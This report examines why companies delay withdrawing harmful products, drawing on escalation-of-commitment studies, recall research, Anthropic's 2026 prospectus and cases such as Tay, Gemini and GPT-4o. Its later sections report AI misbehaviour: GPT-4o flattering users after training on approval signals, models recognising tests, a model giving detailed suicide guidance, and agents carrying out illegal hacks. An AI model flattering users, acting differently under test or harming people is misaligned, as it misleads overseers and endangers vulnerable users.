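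Recent attempts to repeat Staw's original experiment cast some doubt on its result. In *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021) translated his materials into Polish and analysed answers from 365 people, about 50% more than Staw had. Participants gave more money to the product line that was doing well. Whether they had made the earlier choice themselves made no detectable difference.

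Białek and colleagues left out one step of Staw's experiment, in which the students who made the first choice wrote a brief justification of it. They dropped this step because writing also improves memory of the material. That was reasonable, but it makes the failure to replicate less informative about executives, who justify their choices all the time. The head of an AI company who has presented a new model on stage and defended it to investors is more like Staw's students than like the Polish participants. It is unknown whether the written justification explains the different results.

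Other tests had mixed results. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found "partial support" for Staw's result in a preregistered replication, in which the researchers recorded their plan in advance. Martens and Orzen (2021), in *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, tested the idea with the standard methods of experimental economics. Their participants responded differently to bad news when it came with a financial loss and when they were responsible for the original investment.

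The evidence for an effect of sunk costs has held up somewhat better than the evidence for an effect of personal responsibility. In *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2021) had people work to earn a lottery ticket, then offered to exchange it for one that was plainly better. About 23% kept the worse ticket. About a third of this effect came from people's general tendency to overvalue what they own, and the rest came from the effort they had already spent. But Białek and colleagues also describe an experiment by Negrini, Riedl and Wibral in which the same people honoured sunk costs in imaginary stories and did the reverse in real choices.

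The sunk-cost bias therefore appears to be real in some settings but much smaller than the airline story implies. Ronayne's participants mostly took the better lottery, while more than four-fifths of Arkes and Blumer's students chose to finish the obsolete plane. Managers have a rational reason to keep a product that still earns a good margin, so it would be a mistake to explain a company's refusal to withdraw one mainly by what it spent on training.

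### Rules and replacements

Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997), in *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, studied senior executives instead of students and asked about products already on the market. The executives tended strongly to stay with a new product after its launch had failed. Neither better information nor asking executives to set their own stopping rule at launch helped much.

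Two remedies did reduce the bias. In one, executives committed at launch to a stopping rule that someone else had set. In the other, which worked slightly better, a new person decided whether to stop or continue. Neither reduced commitment to the comparison group's level, so even people who had no part in the launch were somewhat too willing to continue.

The difference between the two kinds of stopping rule has an intuitive explanation, though the experiment does not prove it. Executives who write their own rule at launch, when they expect success, can set the threshold at a level they think the product will never reach. They may also feel free to revise a rule they wrote themselves. AI developers' own policies on when to stop using a model raise the same problem.

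Later work partly supports bringing in a new decision-maker. *How decision failures shape escalation of commitment* (Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester, 2026) summarises two experiments by Lee and colleagues with 208 participants. People escalated most for goals they had set themselves, less for goals others had assigned to them and least for goals they had inherited. A feeling of responsibility did not explain the difference. Schultze and Schulz-Hardt (2022) tested a change of decision-maker directly in *Does change of responsibility reduce escalating commitment?*, and a public register of replications classes their results as mixed. Bringing in a newcomer is probably worthwhile, but a company may gain little if the newcomer is as enthusiastic about the product as the person they replace.

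Another popular remedy, making managers answer for how they reached a decision and not only for its outcome, has done worse. Simonson and Staw proposed it in *Deescalation Strategies* (1992). In *Effects of process and outcome accountability on escalating commitment* (2021), Schulz-Hardt and colleagues followed the original procedure as closely as they could and did not reproduce its effects. They then tested a stronger form of accountability, and the same register records the replication as failed.

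An earlier mistake can make managers either quicker or slower to stop a project. Nickel and colleagues ran two experiments, with 302 participants in all, on how such mistakes affect innovation managers. Managers who had persisted with a project that failed expected to regret doing so again, and this made some of them quicker to stop. Managers who had abandoned a project that later looked promising expected to regret another early exit, and those strongly motivated by gains then held on longer. An AI company that withdraws a model and then sees a rival succeed with a similar one could likewise become slower to withdraw the next.

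Success may be just as much of a problem. In an experiment with 136 people, Bragger and colleagues found that earlier success delayed exit from failing ventures, especially when feedback was ambiguous (also summarised by Nickel and colleagues). The leaders of a fast-growing AI company have had plenty of success, and early reports of harm are often ambiguous.

All these remedies were designed for products that lose money, so their failure showed in the accounts. A stopping rule based on sales would never remove Panalba. The rule would have to be based on deaths or some other measure of harm to outsiders, and someone with no stake in the profits would have to measure it.

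### Giving up value to meet a target

Managers may also keep a product on sale because withdrawing it reduces this quarter's earnings, while the lawsuits and lost trust that withdrawal prevents might be years away. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting*, surveyed and interviewed more than 400 financial executives about such trade-offs. To meet an earnings target, 80% said they would cut discretionary spending, such as research, advertising and maintenance, and about 55% said they would delay a new project even if this slightly reduced long-term value. To make earnings smoother from one period to the next, 78% said they would give up some value, though most of them would give up only a little.

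These answers are striking because executives have little reason to exaggerate their willingness to damage their own company, and the Panalba results suggest that people describe themselves as more responsible than they turn out to be. But a survey cannot show how often executives acted this way or how much value their companies lost. Graham and colleagues also did not ask about dangerous products, and an executive who would postpone a project to meet a forecast might be horrified at the idea of leaving a lethal drug on sale.

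The pressure also depends on how a company is financed. A privately held company has no quarterly analyst forecasts to meet, though its managers may be just as anxious about its figures in the months before it raises money.

### What a recall costs shareholders

Studies of real recalls give firmer evidence of what withdrawing a product costs a company. Most of this evidence comes from event studies, which use a share's past movements relative to the stock market to predict how its price would have moved around the date of an announcement without the news. Researchers subtract the predicted movement from the actual one and average the difference over many announcements, so that unrelated events at individual companies largely cancel out.

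In *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*, Jarrell and Peltzman (1985) applied this method to drug and car recalls. They concluded that shareholders lost much more than the direct costs, such as repairing cars or destroying drugs. For example, if a hypothetical recall cost $50 million to carry out and the company's value fell by $300 million, the other $250 million would reflect further losses that investors expected, possibly including lost sales and lawsuits.

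Shareholders of competing companies also lost money, which complicates the earlier assumption that rivals gain the customers whom a withdrawal drives away. A recall can hurt rivals if buyers conclude that the whole type of product is unsafe, or if investors expect tougher regulation for everyone.

In a 1988 re-examination published in the same journal, Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly disputed the findings on cars. After correcting problems in the data, they found little evidence that car recalls had significantly reduced the value of the manufacturers or their competitors. They did not dispute the findings on drugs. The size of the penalty thus seems to depend on the industry, and perhaps on how routine recalls have become. Car owners are used to recalls, so a car recall is less alarming than the withdrawal of a medicine.

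A fall in the share price is also an imperfect measure of what a company loses by withdrawing a product, because investors often learn about the recall and the fault on the same day. Part of the fall would have happened anyway once the fault became known, and keeping the product on sale would only have postponed that part. If managers look at past share prices and conclude that a recall cost $300 million, most of that loss may have come from the company having made something dangerous.

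### Early and late recalls

If investors rewarded promptness, a company would have a financial reason to act early, but the evidence on whether they do conflicts. *Does a Firm's Product-Recall Strategy Affect Its Financial Value?* (Chen, Ganesan and Liu, 2009) compares companies that recalled consumer products proactively with companies that waited. The proactive companies' share prices fell further. One explanation is that investors took a prompt recall as a sign that the problem was serious.

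*Does It Pay to Recall Your Product Early?* (Eilert, Jayachandran and colleagues, 2017) found that investors penalized car manufacturers for delaying recalls. It also found that manufacturers took longer to recall cars with more severe faults, which is the opposite of what safety requires. Reluctance to pay a larger bill would explain that pattern, but so might the difficulty of tracing a serious defect, since an engineer may need more time to understand why an engine catches fire than why a light fails.

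Both studies could be right. Investors may react badly both to a surprise toaster recall and to a car company that is slow to resolve a problem regulators are already investigating. If so, a company has more financial reason to act quickly once outsiders know about a fault than when it alone knows.

*Hiding in the Herd* (Mukherjee, Ball and colleagues, 2022) found that car recalls tend to come in clusters, and that the first company in a cluster suffers a larger fall in its share price than those that follow. A manufacturer that knows of a fault therefore has a reason to wait for another company to announce a recall first.

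Other researchers have studied which companies have more recalls. *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures* (Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam, 2017) found that companies with more debt had more frequent and more serious recalls. *Throwing Caution to the Wind* (Wowak, Mannor and Wowak, 2015) found more recalls at companies that paid their chief executives more heavily in stock options. An option lets its holder buy shares at a fixed price, so the executive profits when the share price rises and can let the option lapse when it falls. The link between options and recalls was weaker for founders and for chief executives who had been in the job longer.

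Neither result directly measures reluctance to recall, because the number of recalls also depends on how many faulty products a company makes. Debt and options seem to encourage companies to cut corners before release, so the financial pressure that makes a withdrawal expensive may also make it more likely to be needed. If debt and options also make managers slower to admit a fault, some faulty products never appear in the recall figures, and these studies understate the damage.

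Who sits on the board may also affect the timing. *The Influence of Female Directors on Product Recall Decisions* (Wowak, Ball and colleagues, 2021) found that makers of medical products with women on the board recalled dangerously faulty products sooner. The companies may have differed in other ways, so this does not prove that the directors caused the difference. The finding is consistent with the Panalba experiment, in which changing who took part in the decision changed the outcome.

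### From cars and drugs to hosted models

A car recall is slow. The manufacturer has to pay for the parts, find the owners and persuade them to visit a garage, and many cars stay on the road unrepaired. The developer of a hosted model does not have to do any of this, so the direct costs that Jarrell and Peltzman subtracted from shareholders' losses would be close to zero.

If fear of regret keeps managers attached to failing projects, it should do so less at AI companies, because a developer can restore a withdrawn model the next day. A drug company that abandons a promising compound may permanently lose it to a competitor.

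When a developer withdraws a hosted AI product, every customer loses access at once, and thousands could be complaining within the hour. A car recall disrupts customers more gradually, because they can usually keep driving until the garage has the part, though doing so may be unwise. The sudden disruption makes withdrawing an AI product more frightening for managers, even when the total disruption is smaller.

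AI faults are also harder to define than faults in a brake, which a regulator can order tested against its specification. The expert testers who had doubts about GPT-4o before its release had no specification to check it against, because no engineering standard limits how agreeable a chatbot may be. This ambiguity gives a manager who wants to keep selling a respectable reason to wait, and it makes a stopping rule hard to write in advance.

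Eilert and colleagues could measure delay in car recalls from the date US regulators opened a formal investigation into a suspected defect. Outsiders seldom have a comparable starting date for a fault in an AI model, so nobody could yet repeat the car studies for AI.

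## What AI companies tell investors about revenue, debt and control

Outsiders seldom see the records of a decision about withdrawing an AI product, but they can learn a lot about the money at stake when a company sells shares to the public, because US law requires it to publish a prospectus describing its revenue, debts, owners and risks. Anthropic filed one with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, on 26 October 2026 and amended it on 2 and 10 November. Its shares began trading on 19 November. It was the first leading model developer to hold an initial public offering (IPO), according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. OpenAI has filed its paperwork confidentially and postponed its listing, so the public knows much less about its finances.

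Investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, so a company has reason to report its figures accurately and disclose every risk its lawyers can identify. John Coffee, a securities-law expert quoted in Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?*, says that disclosing the risks limits Anthropic's liability for securities fraud if disaster strikes. Liability for harm done by its products is separate. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counted about 94 pages of risks in a filing of roughly 300. Anthropic's warning that safety measures could reduce its revenue shows that the company is exposed to that loss, but not that managers expect it or would drop the safety measures to avoid it.

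### A large loss that used little cash

Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier, but made a net loss of $80.7 billion. According to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026), about $72.4 billion of that loss came from changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments. A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. If a company borrows $1 billion this way and the shares its lenders could claim rise in value to $5 billion, its accounts show a debt of $5 billion and a loss of $4 billion, even though it has not paid out any cash.

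Anthropic's operations came close to breaking even. International Business Times' *When Is Anthropic's IPO?* gives an operating loss of $693 million for the half-year and an operating cash inflow of about $3.9 billion. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, even though it removed two models for all users under a government order on 12 June.

Anthropic's cash is therefore a better guide than its headline loss to whether it could afford a withdrawal. According to FinanzNachrichten's *Anthropic Sets IPO Price Range At $70-$78 Per Share; Launches Roadshow* (2026), the company had raised $141.1 billion by 30 September and held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, or about $185 million a day. Switching off every product for three days would have cost roughly $550 million in revenue, or 0.4% of those reserves.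 Anthropic is not in the position of the invented company with $100 million in cash, which preferred to risk an accident because a two-month withdrawal would have bankrupted it.

### Fixed payments and customers who can leave

Anthropic would find a longer withdrawal harder to afford because it has promised large payments to the companies that supply its computers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) gives the terms of Anthropic's deals with Amazon and SpaceXAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, quotes the *Wall Street Journal*'s figures for the other suppliers.

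| Supplier | Promised spending | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036, whatever Anthropic's usage |
| Google | $111 billion | Payable whatever Anthropic's usage |
| Microsoft | $31 billion | Payable whatever Anthropic's usage |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029, at about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is ready |
| Nscale and Lambda | Up to $86 billion | Rental of Nvidia chips until 2033 and 2034 |

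These contracts are only part of the total. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) notes that Anthropic left its table of contractual obligations blank through five confidential amendments and the October filing. Early estimates of its computing commitments ranged from about $450 billion to $800 billion. The amendment of 10 November puts the total at $900.9 billion, including leases, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Sets $70 to $78 IPO Price Range*. That total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under arrangements with no fixed amount. Citing Reuters, 24 Chasa's *Anthropic подаде документи за излизане на борсата* (2026) reports an earlier figure of $518 billion, about 80% of which Anthropic either could not cancel or had to pay whether or not it used the capacity.

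These committed costs make a withdrawal more expensive. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. For each month off sale, it would have lost about $1.2 billion of margin if switching off its products had ended all that spending, or its full monthly revenue of about $2.7 billion if it had ended none. The loss from a sudden withdrawal would probably be closer to the higher figure, because most of the contracts would continue and Anthropic uses some of the computers to train new models.

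If Anthropic withdrew one model, however, it might use the freed computers to run or train others. It warns investors that it is short of computing capacity, according to Vedomosti's *Anthropic идет на биржу* (2026). Anthropic may also be able to cancel its SpaceXAI agreements. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, notes that SpaceX's prospectus describes a deal worth $1.25 billion a month that either side could cancel. The two companies have since enlarged their agreements. If the new ones keep that right to cancel, Anthropic could stop paying much of its largest monthly bill.

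The payments also grow over time. About $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months after September 2026, and FinanzNachrichten puts the total up to the end of 2030 at $451.6 billion. After the first 12 months, the payments average about $117 billion a year, whereas Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion. Anthropic can make these payments only if its sales keep growing or investors keep providing money. CNA's *Anthropic's path from AI startup to industry-defining IPO* (2026) cites an August Reuters report that Anthropic projected revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion in 2028. Losing a few days' revenue would barely affect that plan, but Anthropic could miss the projection if several large customers left for a rival.

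Five customers supplied 25% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*. Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller* reports that many of the largest customers have no long-term contracts and can cut their spending or stop buying. In 2025, 47% of revenue came through Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms, so those two companies also have some commercial influence over Anthropic.

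Anthropic tells investors that new models drive customers' use of its services, and therefore its revenue, and that it releases models in a continuous, overlapping series. Withdrawing the newest model is therefore expensive. But because releases overlap, customers can usually switch to an older model temporarily, which gives them less reason to go to a competitor.

Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, their price can fall as soon as investors expect a withdrawal to drive customers away. The company was worth about $1.5 trillion at the offer price of $83 a share. A 1% fall from that value would cost shareholders about $15 billion, roughly equal to 80 days of third-quarter revenue. Managers considering a short withdrawal could therefore worry much more about losing customers afterwards than about losing sales while the product is off.

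### Caution that has cost money

Anthropic has also given investors evidence that it will accept some commercial setbacks for safety. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026), the company delayed training a new model for more than a month to better protect its model weights from theft. Anthropic warns that safety measures may slow its progress against competitors and affect revenue growth. But customers could keep paying for the existing models during the training delay.

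A dispute with the Pentagon put some of Anthropic's existing sales at risk. Nolan reports that the company refused to let the US government use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a national security risk. Anthropic has challenged the designation in court and warns that the dispute could lead other customers to delay or forgo purchases. Its leaders were evidently willing to lose business over how a customer might use a model, but they have not had to show they would do so over a fault in a model that thousands of businesses use.

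The prospectus also gives a reason to expect such faults. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports Anthropic's statement that models sometimes develop unexpected abilities in training, which may go unnoticed until after release. Models may also recognise when they are being tested, which limits what safety tests can establish. Anthropic calls safety work "resource-intensive," says its returns are unclear, and says it competes with computing power and staff for limited funds. In a sample week in July, Anthropic used about 6% of its AI research computing power for safety. The amount of computing power that safety work needs varies, so that percentage does not measure how cautious the company is.

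On the day of Anthropic's listing, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that the company would take as long as necessary to make sure its systems were safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he added, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He was talking about the pace of training and deployment, and did not say what would make Anthropic withdraw a model already in use.

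Anthropic also warns that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident. A company worth $1.5 trillion could pay for the $20 billion accident in the earlier example many times over, so it is not judgment proof for harm on that scale. But a much larger accident could leave it unable to pay in full, because most of its market value comes from profits that investors expect in the future, and much of that value would disappear if a catastrophe ended those expectations. Victims would then compete with computer suppliers and lenders for whatever cash remained.

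### What the law asks of directors

The law does not usually prevent a company from withdrawing a harmful product, although people often claim that it forces companies to maximise profit. In Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, courts normally leave a business decision alone if the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and had no personal conflict of interest. An ordinary company's board could justify a withdrawal by pointing to the lawsuits it would avoid and the trust it would keep, even if profits fell for several years.

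The claim does have some basis. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a Delaware court struck down a defensive measure that Craigslist's two controlling shareholders had adopted against eBay, a minority shareholder, to protect the classified-advertising site's public-spirited culture. The judge held that directors of an ordinary for-profit company cannot openly reject the aim of making money for its shareholders. A board that announced it would withdraw a safe and profitable product purely to benefit strangers might therefore face legal trouble.

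Directors can also be sued for paying too little attention to safety. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's supreme court allowed a shareholder to sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products had been linked to three deaths. The shareholder alleged that the board had made no effort to set up a system for overseeing food safety.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of for-profit company whose directors must consider more than shareholders' returns. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says the directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the company's stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

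Delaware's statute does not specify how much weight each interest gets. Directors meet their duty if their decision is informed and disinterested, and if some person of sound judgment would approve it. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the balance, so an outsider harmed by a model could not use this duty to make the board withdraw it. The duty gives a board one less excuse for keeping a harmful product on sale, but a board that honestly weighed the harm and kept selling would probably be within the law.

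The wording may still influence directors. In the Panalba experiment, boards with a similar duty were much less likely than ordinary boards to fight the ban on the dangerous drug, though few recalled the drug.

Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested before the listing that Anthropic's public benefit status could lead some investors to discount the shares. Any such discount did not prevent Anthropic from selling the shares at $83, above the $70 to $78 it had expected.

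### Who controls Anthropic

Public investors in Anthropic buy Class A shares, which carry one vote each. On most shareholder matters, they cannot outvote the seven co-founders, who together control a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial stake in the company, can elect and remove a majority of the board. According to Mowshowitz's reading in thezvi, Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares, and the founders and employees acting together can overrule the Trust.

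The founders' control could last a long time. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* explains that their control starts to lapse only if the group holding the Class F share includes fewer than three of them for 90 consecutive days. The company then cancels the share after a 450-day transition. The Trust would then have more influence, because it would still choose most of the directors.

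The Class F share pays its holders nothing, but the founders have a large financial interest in the company. Vedomosti reports that each holds about 232 million to 245 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price. Entrepreneur Middle East's *Anthropic Files for Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that they have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, which would still leave each with about $4 billion. A founder may also want pledged shares to be worth as much as possible when the charity receives them.

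Critics argue that nothing in these arrangements binds Anthropic to caution. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* (2026), published before the prospectus was public, bases this argument on the company's record. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if its safety measures fell behind, and by June it had raised money at a much higher valuation and applied to list its shares. The article acknowledges that this sequence does not prove that money caused the change. After reading the prospectus, Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic plays down its willingness to pay for safety and would slow its development of more powerful models only if the whole industry did. He also doubts that the Trust will work as a safety body, though he thinks it could provide good governance.

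In the company's defence, founder control protects it from outside shareholders who might object to a costly withdrawal. *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* (Jarvis, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that voting shareholders may find it difficult to replace directors and managers. If a withdrawal halved the share price, the founders could keep their jobs, whereas the managers of an ordinary listed company might lose theirs. The founders could also ignore quarterly targets, which most respondents in the survey of financial executives said they would cut useful spending to meet.

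This protection guards against only one source of pressure. Customers can still switch to competitors, and suppliers still expect to be paid. Employees who own shares would lose money if the price fell, and some might leave. Anthropic also warns that it may need to raise more money sooner than expected, and new investors, even without votes, would pay less for its shares if they feared further withdrawals.

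Founder control would let the founders switch off a very profitable model over shareholders' objections, but it would also let them keep a harmful one on sale. The Trust could replace most of the board in response, unless the founders and employees combined to overrule it. The critics are right that the structure does not require a withdrawal, but it does make one easier for leaders who already want it, as Anthropic's defenders say.

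### OpenAI's postponed listing

OpenAI has faced similar financial pressures, although the available figures are older and less reliable because it has not published a prospectus. Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s* (2025) puts OpenAI's computing commitments in December 2025 at $1.4 trillion, when its annualised revenue was about $20 billion. OpenAI forecast an operating loss of $74 billion for 2028, about three-quarters of the revenue it expected that year. These forecasts predate the growth of 2026, so they show how much expansion OpenAI was counting on rather than what it can afford now.

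OpenAI's business is also a public benefit corporation. A restructuring in October 2025 gave the non-profit OpenAI Foundation the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. Delaware's attorney general accepted the restructuring on the condition that, on questions of safety and security, the directors consider only the company's mission and not shareholders' financial interests. On paper, this is stricter than Anthropic's duty to balance such interests with its mission. OpenAI's directors could not count lost revenue as a reason to delay withdrawing a dangerous model, although they could still doubt that the model was dangerous.

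On 12 September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told *Fortune* that the company no longer planned to sell shares to the public that year. He gave safety as the reason and said it was "an ill-advised moment to go public." Amodei had called for slower AI development the same day, and several AI agents had recently carried out illegal hacks.

Safety may not have changed OpenAI's plans very much. The Hindustan Times article on Anthropic's possible delay notes that OpenAI had already indicated it was unlikely to be ready to list before 2027. Investor.bg's *Anthropic планира листване още през 2026 г* reports that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in November 2025 that a listing was not a near-term plan. But Axios expected in June 2026 that OpenAI would have published its prospectus by the time Anthropic set its share price.

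OpenAI's finances may instead explain the delay. A listing would have let the public compare its losses and computing bills with Anthropic's, and a company with weak figures might prefer to wait. But a company that urgently needs cash also has a strong reason to list, so weak finances could have led OpenAI either to delay or to go ahead. No public document shows which consideration decided the matter, and both may have played a part.

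Even if Altman's explanation is complete, OpenAI gave up much less by postponing a share sale than it would by withdrawing a deployed product, because it kept its customers and could still raise money privately. When OpenAI publishes a prospectus, it should show how much cash the company held in September 2026 and how soon its computing payments were due, which would make the financial explanation easier to test.

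## AI products that were pulled, patched or kept on sale

Anthropic's prospectus shows how much a withdrawal could cost, but only past cases show what companies do when a product on sale turns out to be harmful. AI developers have switched off some products within hours and left others running for months after the first complaints. Outsiders usually know more about when a company acted than why, so some cases reveal much more about motive than others.

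### Two free products

In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that imitated a young American woman. Users soon got it to post racist and abusive messages, and Microsoft took it offline after 16 hours. The company apologised and said a coordinated attack had exploited a weakness it had overlooked. In November 2022 Meta released Galactica, a model meant to summarise research and write scientific articles. Scientists complained that it produced convincing nonsense. Meta closed the public demonstration after three days, but researchers could still download the weights.

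Both products were free, so the companies had almost no profit or customers to lose by switching them off, and much of the harm was embarrassment to the companies themselves. A company that cared only about money would have acted just as fast. The two cases are therefore weak evidence of how a company would treat a product it relies on for revenue.

Shah (2026), in *Ship It, Then Apologize*, draws a different lesson from Tay and later reversals. Writing just after the US government ordered Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5, he argues that companies release products widely, discover the faults in public, pull back and move on. They can do this because most of the disruption falls on customers, who must find a replacement at short notice. If he is right, we should expect companies to be fairly willing to withdraw products and too willing to release them. His argument fits Tay and Galactica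 well, but it fits less well when customers can cancel a subscription, because the company then loses revenue.

### Gemini's images of people

A company can often remove the faulty part of a product and keep selling the rest. In February 2024, users of Google's chatbot, Gemini, found that it drew racially diverse Founding Fathers and Nazi-era German soldiers. Google stopped Gemini from generating any images of people but kept the chatbot and its other image generation available. It did this a few days after complaints began to spread and about three weeks after the feature was released.

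Google said it had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had failed to account for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests. Shah notes that the repair took months. Google began restoring images of people in late August, starting with paying customers.

Google left out a popular feature for as long as six months, so it was evidently willing to accept some inconvenience to customers. But few people were likely to cancel a subscription over it, and rushing a faulty version back would have brought more ridicule. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, had already fallen by about 4% on the Monday after the removal. As with product recalls, some of that fall may reflect the fault rather than the removal.

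### How a flattering model passed its tests

GPT-4o was a much more valuable product. OpenAI released it in May 2024, and it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). Wu cites estimates from the analytics company Appfigures that ChatGPT's mobile revenue rose 22% on the day OpenAI announced the model. People who had worked on its training told the *Wall Street Journal* that staff credited it with big jumps in daily users in 2024 and 2025. The Greek newspaper To Vima republished that report as *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model*.

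The sycophantic update of April 2025 resulted from how OpenAI trains its models. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, the company scores them with several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

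OpenAI then compared candidate versions on small groups of users. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. One version, which staff called HH, did best. Four employees said that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it every day. By then, how often people returned had become an important measure of success at the company.

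OpenAI's Model Behavior team, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, tried HH before the release and thought it felt off. OpenAI wrote in its post-mortem that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had created a discussion channel specifically about sycophancy. If they are right, the objections were more specific than OpenAI's account implies, and the company has a weaker excuse for the release in saying it was honestly unsure.

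OpenAI may have had a commercial motive for trusting the user data over its testers, depending on how its managers interpreted the data. Hannah Wong, an OpenAI spokeswoman, said the company tracks whether people return because this shows that ChatGPT is useful. People who return every day are also more likely to pay, so the return rate measures both usefulness and potential revenue. No published document shows an OpenAI manager arguing for HH because it would earn more.

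OpenAI was also under pressure to move quickly. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* cites a *Financial Times* report from 10 April 2025 that the company had substantially cut the time and resources for safety testing. More testing might not have helped, because OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. Its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

### What the rollback restored

The quick rollback was cautious and also served OpenAI's commercial interest. The company lost little by it, because ChatGPT stayed on sale and its most vocal users hated the update.

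OpenAI went back to a March version, known internally as GG, which was also sycophantic. Altman wrote that the last couple of updates had made the model too flattering. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company did not want to lose GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding by going back further. OpenAI accepted a known fault to keep a better product, but the choice need not have been cynical, because the improvements were useful to customers as well as to the company.

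OpenAI had also received warnings of a more serious problem. In March 2025 Altman and other leaders got a wave of emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them in a way no human had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into the emails. OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for psychological distress, so the company did not know how common such conversations were.

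Some OpenAI employees had foreseen years earlier that chatbots could harm vulnerable users. In 2020 the company supplied the model for Replika, an app that lets people create chatbot companions, and OpenAI staff argued about whether vulnerable users were becoming dependent on these companions. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research, tested the model with questions about suicide and eating disorders and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its models for adult content. OpenAI was therefore willing to lose at least one customer while it was small.

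In late 2024 OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. Lonely or distressed people may use a chatbot more, so the result does not prove that ChatGPT harmed them. But the finding gave OpenAI reason to be suspicious of a version that people returned to more often.

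Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. Journalists cannot tell from such cases how many of the crises ChatGPT caused and how many would have happened anyway among its hundreds of millions of users.

### Users who wanted the model back

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o. GPT-5 validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews technology for families, and psychiatrists at Stanford University later found that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations.

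Many users were furious. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes one who said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety, depression and "some of the darkest periods of my life." Altman quickly gave way. In a Reddit discussion that Willison (2025) recorded on his blog, he promised to bring the model back for Plus subscribers and to "watch usage to determine how long to support it." By 12 August all paying customers could select it again. Altman also promised plenty of notice before any future removal. Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism* reports that he called it a mistake to suddenly withdraw models that people relied on in their work.

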